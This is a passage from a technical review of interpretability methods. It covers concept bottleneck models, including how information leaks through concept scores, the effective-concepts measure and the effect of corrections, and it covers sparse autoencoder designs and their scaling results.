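where a larger λ holds the estimates closer to the concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the X-rays and only 0.01 for the birds. Independent training fits *f* to true values alone, so *f* cannot learn to exploit the exact size of an estimate. Sequential training makes that possible, and joint training also lets the label loss reshape the estimates themselves.

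The way the birds are labelled affects many later results. Every bird of a species has the same 112 values, whereas the X-ray labels describe each knee separately. A bird's label for wing colour is therefore the same even when the photograph does not show its wings. The surest way to estimate such a label is to recognise the species and infer the wing colour from it, which reverses the intended order.

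The main practical advantage of a CBM is that a person can correct it. If the model misses a bone spur, the radiologist changes that one estimate, and *f* computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections significantly improved accuracy. They can be awkward to make because *f* often takes raw scores as input, before a sigmoid function converts them to probabilities between 0 and 1, and a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score. Almudévar and colleagues explain that the usual workaround is to insert the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

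### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling 112 attributes takes 112 times as much annotation work as labelling one. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) say this is why researchers test CBMs on such a narrow range of data. Of the 123 papers they surveyed, 72 used the same set of bird photographs.

Later methods use other models to supply the concepts and their labels. A language model first lists visual features that might identify each class. Many methods then score these phrases with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. If *z* is the image's vector and *t* is the vector for "a red crest on the head", the concept's score is their dot product or a variant of it.

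The methods differ mainly in what they do with the scores. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), post-hoc CBMs and LaBo feed CLIP's scores directly to the final layer. LaBo selects its phrases from a larger pool, favouring a varied set that helps distinguish the classes. A label-free CBM (LF-CBM) instead trains a new concept layer on top of an existing image network, with CLIP's scores as the targets. Another approach takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards.

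*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a text description. Grounding DINO searches each training image for every candidate concept and draws boxes around possible matches. The researchers discard boxes with low confidence and drop any concept that never receives a box. This filtering removes phrases such as "loud music", which an earlier method had included in its vocabulary for images. The concept layer then learns to predict which concepts have boxes in each image.

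These automatic labels can be poor. Debole and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's labels with human ones. On the birds, they found a precision (the share of reported concepts that are present) of 0.97 and a recall (the share of present concepts that are reported) of 0.90. Precision was 0.56 and recall 0.54 on photographs of celebrities, and 0.18 and 0.64 on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The detector can presumably handle words like "red", so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike its training data. Even for the birds the quality is uncertain, since Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of only about 0.72 in their own check.

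If the final layer used concepts by their meanings, it might be possible to swap one sensible vocabulary for another. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to allow this. A small network computes each concept's weights from the text vector of its name, so a new phrase gets weights without retraining. Du and colleagues replaced the whole vocabulary with phrases from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. With their stronger image network, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, but from 80.5% to 23.1% on the birds. In one example, "a central quad or lawn" became "a quad/lawn", and the two phrases contributed similar but unequal amounts to recognising a campus. Some of the loss may come from real differences between the vocabularies, and Du and colleagues report that the model adapts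 after one further pass through the training data. Without that pass, the weights for fine-grained classes depend heavily on the wording.

### Concept layers in language models

The same structure works for text. A model can score a restaurant review on concepts such as the writer's opinion of the food, and a final layer then predicts the rating from those scores. Most CBMs handle images, but Srivastava and colleagues cite several language models with concept layers for text classification, including one from 2024 by Sun, Oikarinen and Weng.

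Skirzyński and colleagues also count "typed decision models" as CBMs. The concepts in these systems are fixed questions about an input. A language model gives a probability for each permitted answer, and a rule that the developer wrote in advance maps the answers to a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. Because the rule is not learned, it cannot come to rely on hidden patterns in the probabilities, although the answers can still be wrong.

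Generating text through a concept layer is harder than classifying it. A review's rating may depend on four opinions, but the next word of a sentence depends on grammar, spelling and the names in the text, which no short list of concepts covers. A designer can accept worse predictions or add an unnamed variable for whatever the list leaves out, though the named variables then explain less of any prediction that relies heavily on the unnamed one. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding such a variable to their image classifiers in future work, so that the named variables can stay pure while the model keeps its accuracy.

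### How a concept score leaks

Suppose two bird species both have red wings. The detector for "red wings" gives photographs of species A a score of 0.90 and photographs of species B a score of 0.98. Both scores correctly indicate red wings. But the final layer can compute 100 × (score − 0.94) and classify a bird as B when the result is positive. The result is −4 for A and +4 for B, so the layer can separate the species even though their wings are the same colour. In both cases, the reason given in the explanation will be "red wings".

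This is leakage, and it also means that correcting a concept score can make the prediction wrong. If a person looks at a bird of species A and correctly confirms that its wings are red, the score becomes 1, the result becomes +6 and the model wrongly switches to species B.

Training often favours leakage, because any further information in the scores can reduce the label loss when the listed concepts don't fully determine the label. Leakage can also arise when training doesn't favour it, because a detector's confidence varies with many features of an image, and a final layer trained on the scores can exploit the variation. A concept can have perfect accuracy and still leak, as "red wings" does here, since accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls.

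According to Srivastava and colleagues, two groups, led by Margeloiu and by Mahinpei, found in 2021 that concept scores helped to predict the label even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task. In 2023, Yan and colleagues found that randomly selected sets of concepts approached the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grew. High accuracy with a large set of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant.

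### Why random concept layers work

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why adding concepts has this effect. They consider a bottleneck even less meaningful than a random list of phrases. An image network produces a vector *z* of *d* numbers, and an untrained concept layer multiplies it by a random matrix to give *k* unnamed scores.

The theorem compares two predictors. One is any linear function of the original vector, *w*·*z* + *b*. The other is the best linear function of the *k* random scores. The expected squared difference between their outputs is at most

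λ_max × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

Here λ_max is the largest variance of *z* in any direction, and ‖*w*‖² is the squared length of *w*. The proof assumes that both layers are linear, that the random numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that *z* has nonzero variance in every direction, and that the final layer can use every score with any weight.

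Each random score measures *z* along one direction, and the final layer can take a weighted sum of the scores to measure *z* along any combination of those directions. In two dimensions, the scores might be *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. Their average is exactly *z*₁, so a classifier that uses *z*₁ loses no information, whatever the two scores are called. In general, *d* random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the final layer can reproduce any *w*.

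With *k* random scores, where *k* is less than *d*, the final layer can reproduce only the part of *w* that lies in the space the random directions span. On average, that part contains *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. The missing share, 1 − *k*/*d*, causes the error, and the variance of *z* limits how much error each unit of missing squared length can add. If *z* has 512 numbers, 256 random scores halve the bound on the error and 512 reduce it to zero.

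Randomness matters to the result for *k* ≥ *d* only because it guarantees that the directions span the space, and named concepts can span it too. CLIP's scores are linear functions of the image vector before any further processing, so a sufficiently large and varied vocabulary can carry the entire vector to the final layer. That layer may then be just an ordinary linear classifier in different coordinates. Debole and colleagues mention vocabularies of up to ten thousand concepts for the birds.

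The theorem doesn't apply if the model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before using it, or if the final layer can use only a few scores. It is also about matching a linear classifier on *z*, so random concepts reach high accuracy only when such a classifier would.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the final layer and reporting how many concepts it uses. The number of effective concepts is

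NEC = (non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

An NEC of 5 means that classes have five non-zero weights on average, so a person can read every contribution to a class's score. In one example with this limit, the model recognises a bobolink almost entirely from "black v on the back", which contributes 4.30, and "black and white striped head", which contributes 1.94.

When a model uses many more than five concepts, a list of the five largest contributions can omit ones that determine the prediction. The researchers deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 0.12% for a VLG-CBM already trained to an NEC of 5, compared with 49% for the label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, neither of which had such a limit.

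The table gives accuracy for three kinds of concept layer. "Average" is the mean accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The image vectors came from CLIP in the first two rows and from a network already trained to classify these birds in the third.

| Images and NEC | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NEC 5 / average | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
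| Birds with CLIP, NEC 5 / average | 25.4% / 40.1% | 31.4% / 52.7% | 60.4% / 66.0% |
| Birds with bird-trained network, NEC 5 / average | 68.9% / 73.4% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 75.8% / 75.8% |

With CLIP's vectors, a small NEC limits leakage, as Srivastava and colleagues intended. The random layer falls well behind the VLG-CBM, whereas on CIFAR-10 it comes close to the best accuracy when the NEC is large enough. But a small NEC doesn't rule out severe leakage. With the bird-trained network and an NEC of 5, the random layer identifies 68.9% of the birds, about 15 points more than the label-free CBM and only 7 less than the VLG-CBM. Five meaningless scores per species probably work this well because the network's vector already separates the species and each class can use the most useful of the 512 available scores.

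The definition also doesn't limit the total number of concepts or the precision of their scores. Each class can use a different five concepts, so the whole model may depend on hundreds. Five scores with eight bits each can carry 40 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. NEC is a useful measure of how much a person has to read, but it limits the information in the bottleneck only indirectly.

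At an NEC of about 30, a readable final layer still reduces accuracy somewhat. Du and colleagues compared several methods on image vectors from a ResNet-50 network. The best concept model reached 64.2% on the birds, compared with 71.0% for an unrestricted classifier, and 66.3% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 73.1%. With vectors from a stronger network, the gaps shrank to 4.7 and 3.5 points. Raising the NEC of their own model to 50, 100 and then the whole vocabulary improved accuracy only slightly on most of the data.

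### The missing bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. A CBM requires the score *z*ⱼ to predict concept *c*ⱼ, but doesn't require it to contain only information about that concept. In the worst case, a single score with unlimited precision could encode the whole image and still predict its concept. Because the scores can contain this extra information, restricting *f* to them does little to limit the information it can use, so Almudévar and colleagues claim that these models never had a bottleneck.

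They want to remove *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information the score gives about the image once we know the concept's true value. In the example of the red-winged birds, the true value is "present" for both species, but the score still distinguishes them. If the species are equally common, the leakage is one bit. It is zero when the score depends only on the concept's value.

Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty for this information, following the information bottleneck method. For a yes-or-no concept, it sets a target score of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalises the squared distance between the score and its target. Scores of 2.3 and 3.5 for two red-winged species would both move towards 3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which obscures any small difference that remains. A coefficient γ sets the penalty's weight relative to the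 accuracy of the labels and concepts.

To test the method, the researchers withheld some attributes that help predict the label, then trained a separate classifier to recover them from the model's scores. The leakage figures below give the average share of uncertainty about these attributes that the scores removed, beyond what the true concept values removed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and AwA2 photographs of animals. The Minimal CBM in the table uses the strongest penalty.

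| Data | Leakage without concepts | Leakage in CBM | Leakage in Minimal CBM | Accuracy of CBM | Accuracy of Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On simple objects, the listed concepts carry little information about the label, yet the ordinary CBM predicts it almost perfectly. Accuracy falls to between 25% and 30% once the penalty removes the leakage, so nearly all of the CBM's success had come from information that its concept names didn't describe.

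Even when average leakage is low, the leaked information can be enough to determine the label. On Shapes3D, a weak penalty reduced the measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. A slightly stronger penalty reduced leakage to 0.2%, and accuracy dropped to 32.2%.

The remedy works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changed the leakage, even at full strength, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still difficult to remove completely from varied data. The bird and animal figures are low for every model, including the one without concepts. If the listed attributes nearly identify the species, they also reveal the withheld attributes, which leaves little for this measure to detect.

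Removing the leakage barely reduced concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds even with the strongest penalty. It also made corrections more dependable. In an ordinary CBM, correcting several concepts could increase the error, as confirming the red wings did above. Minimal CBMs with weak and medium penalties benefited most from corrections, particularly when a person corrected only some of the concepts.

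Some earlier designs, called "hard" CBMs, round the concept estimates to yes or no before predicting the label. They reached accuracies of only 24% to 30% on the two sets of simple objects, so their predictions used little beyond the concepts. But their scores before rounding leaked about as much as those of an ordinary CBM. A person therefore has to read the rounded values rather than those scores to see what the prediction depends on.

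Concept embedding models give every concept a vector instead of a single number. On MPI3D, leakage rose to 43.2%, more than in the network without any concept training. The extra numbers make high accuracy more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it is no longer clear what each concept variable contains.

### Leakage in machine-made concepts

Debole and colleagues measured whether concepts labelled by CLIP and similar models leak more than hand-labelled ones. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. Then they trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain extra information about it. They repeated this as they added concepts one at a time, averaged the positive differences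 in performance, and divided by the average gap between the true-value classifier's performance and a perfect score of 1. If the true values always gave a performance of 0.6 and the scores always gave 0.8, the leakage would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

All the compared models used the same human vocabulary for each data set. For Shapes3D, the label was whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object. For the celebrity photographs it was the person's gender, and for the birds it was the species. One additional model learned from the yes-or-no answers of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images.

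| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ordinary CBM) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA's answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The methods rank differently on each of the three data sets. VLG-CBM leaks the least on Shapes3D but nearly the most on the celebrity data set, while the CLIP models do much better on the celebrity data set than on Shapes3D. On the bird data set, the hand-labelled CBM leaks the most.

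A leakage figure can also be low because the concept scores contain little information to leak. This happened on Shapes3D, where VLG-CBM's label predictions were close to random. The figures for the birds are probably low for another reason. If every bird of a species has the same concept values, even a few weakly related concepts can narrow down the species a lot, and a model's noisier scores will seldom do better. The measure counts only the cases in which the scores do better than the true concept values, so it can miss a model that gets a concept wrong but encodes other useful information instead.

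In the same experiments, a model's label performance was a poor guide to the quality of the concepts used to explain its predictions. On Shapes3D, the label-free CBM scored 0.96 at predicting the label, nearly equal to the hand-labelled model's 0.99, but its concept estimates scored 0.31 on a measure where the hand-labelled model scored 0.99.

### When corrections make predictions worse

Skirzyński and colleagues used artificial data to study what happens when people correct such models. The models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the sorting rule, they know which concepts matter and can give the models better or worse lists of concepts. The first two rows below use hand-labelled CBMs, and the others use label-free CBMs. The corrections always supply the true values.

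| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would notice in a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With automatic concepts, replacing wrong concept scores with the true values makes the model less accurate. To find the cause, the researchers rounded each score at 0.5, which keeps the model's own yes-or-no answers but removes the exact scores. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the true values, so the models had been relying on the exact scores. The test needs no true concept labels, so it is an easy way to check any CBM for leakage. Corrections also lowered accuracy on two real data sets.

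The corrections barely lowered the performance of concept embedding models, which stayed near 85% on all three automatic lists. But the procedure made corrections for only about 5% of the robots, so the result doesn't show that the models' concepts were sound.

An incomplete list causes a different failure. The annotator's list named six specific foot shapes from the training sample, but 40% of the test robots had other shapes. For those robots, every foot concept was false, and no correction could indicate whether the feet were pointed or flat. With all concepts corrected, the CBM correctly classified 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network without a bottleneck. The concept embedding models encoded the missing foot shape, and a separate classifier could recover it with 99% accuracy, but the models' own final layers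 had learned only from familiar foot shapes and couldn't use it.

The benefit of corrections also depends on who or what makes them. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about roughly 80% of the concepts. On the lists of genuine concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether a robot had knees, which was also the concept that most often needed correcting. Average concept accuracy doesn't show whether the corrector and the bottleneck model make mistakes on the same concepts.

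A longer list of concepts also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. In a second task, a model checks completed Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At an error rate of 3%, the share is about 56%. The experiments showed a similar effect. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. Even so, the CBM could classify 59% of the blurred boards without help while meeting a target of 99% accuracy, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. In Sudoku, the concepts fully determine the label and the rule that combines them is simple, which is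 rarely true of photographs.

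## Sparse dictionaries learned by reconstruction

Nobody could write down every concept in a language model's activations, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of concepts by training to reconstruct each activation from a few active latents.

### From activation to code and back

The basic design, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, has two lines of algebra:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

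*x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*

The encoder subtracts a learned vector *b* from the activation *x*, much as PCA subtracts the mean. For each latent, it then computes the dot product of the result with that latent's row of the matrix *W*ₑ and adds a learned bias from *c*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero to give the code *z*, whose entries are the latents' strengths. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction, a column of *W*ₔ, sums the products and adds *b* back.

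Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has five latents. The activation is *x* = (5.5, 4.5, 0) and *b* is (1, 0, −1), so the encoder takes *x* − *b* = (4.5, 4.5, 1) as input. To keep the example short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the latents already have names.

| Latent | Direction | Reading | Bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 6.3 | −1.3 | 5 |
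| Rhyming verse | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| End of a line | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.9 | −0.9 | 1 |
| French | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, −1, 0) | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Three latents are active. The decoder computes 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.6, 0, −0.8), which is (4.6, 4.2, 0.8). Adding *b* gives the reconstruction (5.6, 4.2, −0.2). The activation minus the reconstruction is (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.14. A decoder that always outputs *b* has a squared error of 41.5.

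The biases matter because the directions overlap. The rabbit reading of 6.3 includes contributions from the verse and line-end concepts, and the latent for French gets a positive reading although the text isn't French. Subtracting a constant corrects these readings in this example, but the right correction depends on which other concepts are present. An encoder with one matrix and one set of biases can therefore make mistakes even if the dictionary is perfect.

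Training adjusts both matrices and both vectors to lower a loss averaged over many activations. In the baseline the loss is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term is the L1 penalty, which pushes strengths towards zero. In the example the strengths sum to 8, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.08 and the loss is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. However, halving every strength and doubling every direction's length would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does.

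### Limiting the active count

The L1 penalty depends on the total size of the strengths, but the quantity of interest is how many are non-zero. One latent at strength 10 incurs the same penalty as ten at strength 1. The penalty also makes the strengths too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If a concept is present with strength *t* and its latent has a direction of length 1, the best strength for that latent alone minimises (*t* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = *t* − λ/2. With λ = 1, strengths of 5, 2 and 1 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and any concept weaker than 0.5 gets a strength of zero. Reducing λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

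Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and choosing new strengths for them to minimise the reconstruction error. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, the new strengths were higher on average. The reconstructions improved but were still worse than those from a design without the penalty, so the penalty must also lead to worse dictionaries or a worse choice of active latents.

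In that other design, TopK, the encoder keeps the *k* largest readings, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. If *k* were 2 in the example, the line-end latent would drop out and the squared error would rise from 0.14 to 0.70. With 32,768 latents, TopK had less error than either the L1 design or an early form of the threshold design described below when the same number of latents were active. It roughly matched gated autoencoders, which avoid shrinkage by deciding separately which latents are active and how strong they are. TopK's advantage over L1 grew with the size of the dictionary.

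TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text is. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, instead keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of activations. Suppose two activations contain perpendicular concepts, with strengths 5, 4 and 3 in the first and 5 and 1 in the second. TopK with *k* = 2 drops the 3, for a squared error of 9. BatchTopK keeps the four largest strengths overall and drops only the 1, for a squared error of 1. Both use an average of two latents per activation. Selecting across the batch can't raise the lowest achievable error, since an equal split is still allowed, and it helps most when activations differ in complexity.

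JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged and a reading below it becomes zero, so weak readings disappear without any shrinkage of the strong ones. The active count can also vary from token to token. The difficulty is in training, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing and so gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use an approximation that acts as if the step at the threshold had a slope. This lets them penalise the active count itself instead of the sum of the strengths. In most of their training, the penalty is

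λ × (2/*L*) × (active count − *L*)²

where *L* is a target. With a target of 50, using 60 latents costs 4λ and using 50 costs nothing.

Sources disagree on which design gives the best curve. Gao and colleagues rated TopK best overall, while McDougall and colleagues call JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Gao and colleagues used earlier methods to train JumpReLU's thresholds, which may explain the disagreement. The two designs differ only slightly, and both clearly improve on the plain L1 penalty.

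Removing the L1 penalty has a drawback that doesn't appear on the curve. TopK doesn't penalize large strengths, so it doesn't matter whether one latent or several rebuild a dominant direction. A component of size 10 can be rebuilt by one aligned latent at strength 10, or by two latents at 60 degrees on either side of it, each at strength 10, whose sideways parts cancel. The L1 penalty would be 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the effect of adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2. The average active count went from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained variance outside the leading principal component stayed at about 14%. But the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 6% to 95%. The two kinds of dictionary are therefore at almost the same point on the curve, even though their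 latents are very different.

Shrinkage is also hard to recognise from length alone, because a reconstruction without shrinkage is still shorter than the original activation when the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from an earlier set of JumpReLU dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the activations. If a perpendicular error accounts for a fifth of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction has √0.8, or about 89%, of the activation's length, even without shrinkage.

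### The scaling results of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained L1 dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models are now several generations old, but the results are still the clearest published account of how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size.

Gao and colleagues took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and trained dictionaries of many sizes until they stopped improving. With *n* latents in the dictionary and *k* active, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

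exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows and the second doesn't. The formula applies only when *k* is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the activation. It gives these values:

| Dictionary size | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
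| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At 131,072 latents, quadrupling the active count reduces the error by 0.08. A dictionary eight times larger reduces it by 0.06 at either active count. With 128 active latents, about three quarters of the largest dictionary's predicted error comes from the second term, which adding more latents would not reduce.

That term describes the trend over the dictionary sizes that people can train. It can't be a true limit, because the infinitely large dictionary described earlier would have no error. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need a constant, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress because the noise has no recurring directions.

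Even the reducible part of the error falls slowly. With 32 active latents, halving it takes a dictionary about 70 times larger. The number of tokens needed to finish training GPT-4 dictionaries grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.65, so the larger dictionary needs about 16 times as many tokens. If training compute is proportional to latents times tokens, halving this part of the error takes about a thousand times as much compute. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

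Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. As described earlier, even with this dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The training loss, which combines reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, fell roughly as a power law in compute. As the compute budget grew, the optimal number of latents increased somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

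The largest of these dictionaries has far fewer working latents than its nominal size suggests. Latents that don't activate on any of 10 million tokens count as dead, and the dead share was about 2%, 35% and 65% in the three dictionaries. The largest therefore had about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no precautions, but only 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary after they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a second training objective, which trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed.

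### Open dictionaries since then

Later work has focused more on covering many models and layers than on training a single enormous dictionary. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of autoencoders for its open Gemma 3 models. According to McDougall and colleagues, it covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate dictionaries for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP sub-layers, which write to that stream.

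Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with target active counts of 10 and 100. At four depths in each model, the residual stream has a wider range of dictionaries, from 16,000 to 1 million latents, with targets of 10, 50 and 150. Outsiders can use these to plot error against active count. The largest dictionaries are far smaller than the largest from 2024, but anyone can download them. Because every layer has dictionaries, researchers can follow a computation through the whole network instead of inspecting one layer.

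Wider dictionaries and higher active counts still improve fidelity. McDougall and colleagues also found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP sub-layer, although the share of unexplained variance was about the same. The residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so the same relative error in it probably damages more of the information that later layers use.

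The variance figures for these newer dictionaries need the same correction as the older ones. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of variance left unexplained outside the leading principal component in Gemma Scope 2 is about 2.1 times the reported unexplained share of total variance. If the reported share were 10%, the dictionary would leave about 21% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

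McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about inventing new autoencoder designs than about using existing ones to study real behaviour. After ordinary training, they briefly trained a few of their dictionaries with an added penalty for changing the model's output. This is a version of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end training that takes less compute.

### Why fidelity improves slowly

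One reason is that each new latent reduces the error by less than the last. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show this for an idealised case in which every concept is a single direction, either present at strength 1 or absent, and the directions are perpendicular. A missing concept adds one unit of error whenever it occurs, so the best dictionary of *N* latents contains the *N* most common concepts. If the *i*-th most common concept occurs with a probability proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), the total error from the missing concepts is roughly proportional to *N* to the power −α. With α = 0.5, halving this error takes four times as many latents. The power laws that researchers measure could therefore come simply from how common different concepts are.

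Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet fits this account. Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for latents matching 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. The dictionaries usually had latents for common concepts but not for rare ones. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

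A model can have information about many concepts that have no latent of their own in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain some information about the others, because broader latents can identify a concept in combination. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A missing latent therefore affects the reconstruction less than it affects the list of concepts a person reads.

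As a dictionary grows, some of its new latents divide concepts it already had, and others represent new ones. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven for narrower concepts related to the city. The larger dictionaries also contained a group of latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. Dividing an existing concept can reduce the reconstruction error, but it leaves fewer latents for concepts that the dictionary lacks.

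This competition is more serious if some concepts are not single directions. An activation might represent the day of the week as a point on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence of circular representations in the open models Mistral and Llama. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on the circle exactly, but most points need two of them at once. If only one can be active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained on average, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. A dictionary trained to keep few latents active can therefore keep adding latents around the circle, each covering a smaller arc.

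Michaud and colleagues observed this tiling in small autoencoders with an L1 penalty. They then calculated its effect when the error on each concept falls as *m* to the power −β, where *m* is the number of latents assigned to that concept. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts in the dictionary grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, meaning a continuous shape such as a circle. So many latents were assigned to it that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts.

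It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows how frequent the concepts are or what shapes the manifolds have. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, extra latents soon stopped helping their small autoencoders. If concepts in language models are similar, most latents would remain available for rarer concepts.

### The leftover error

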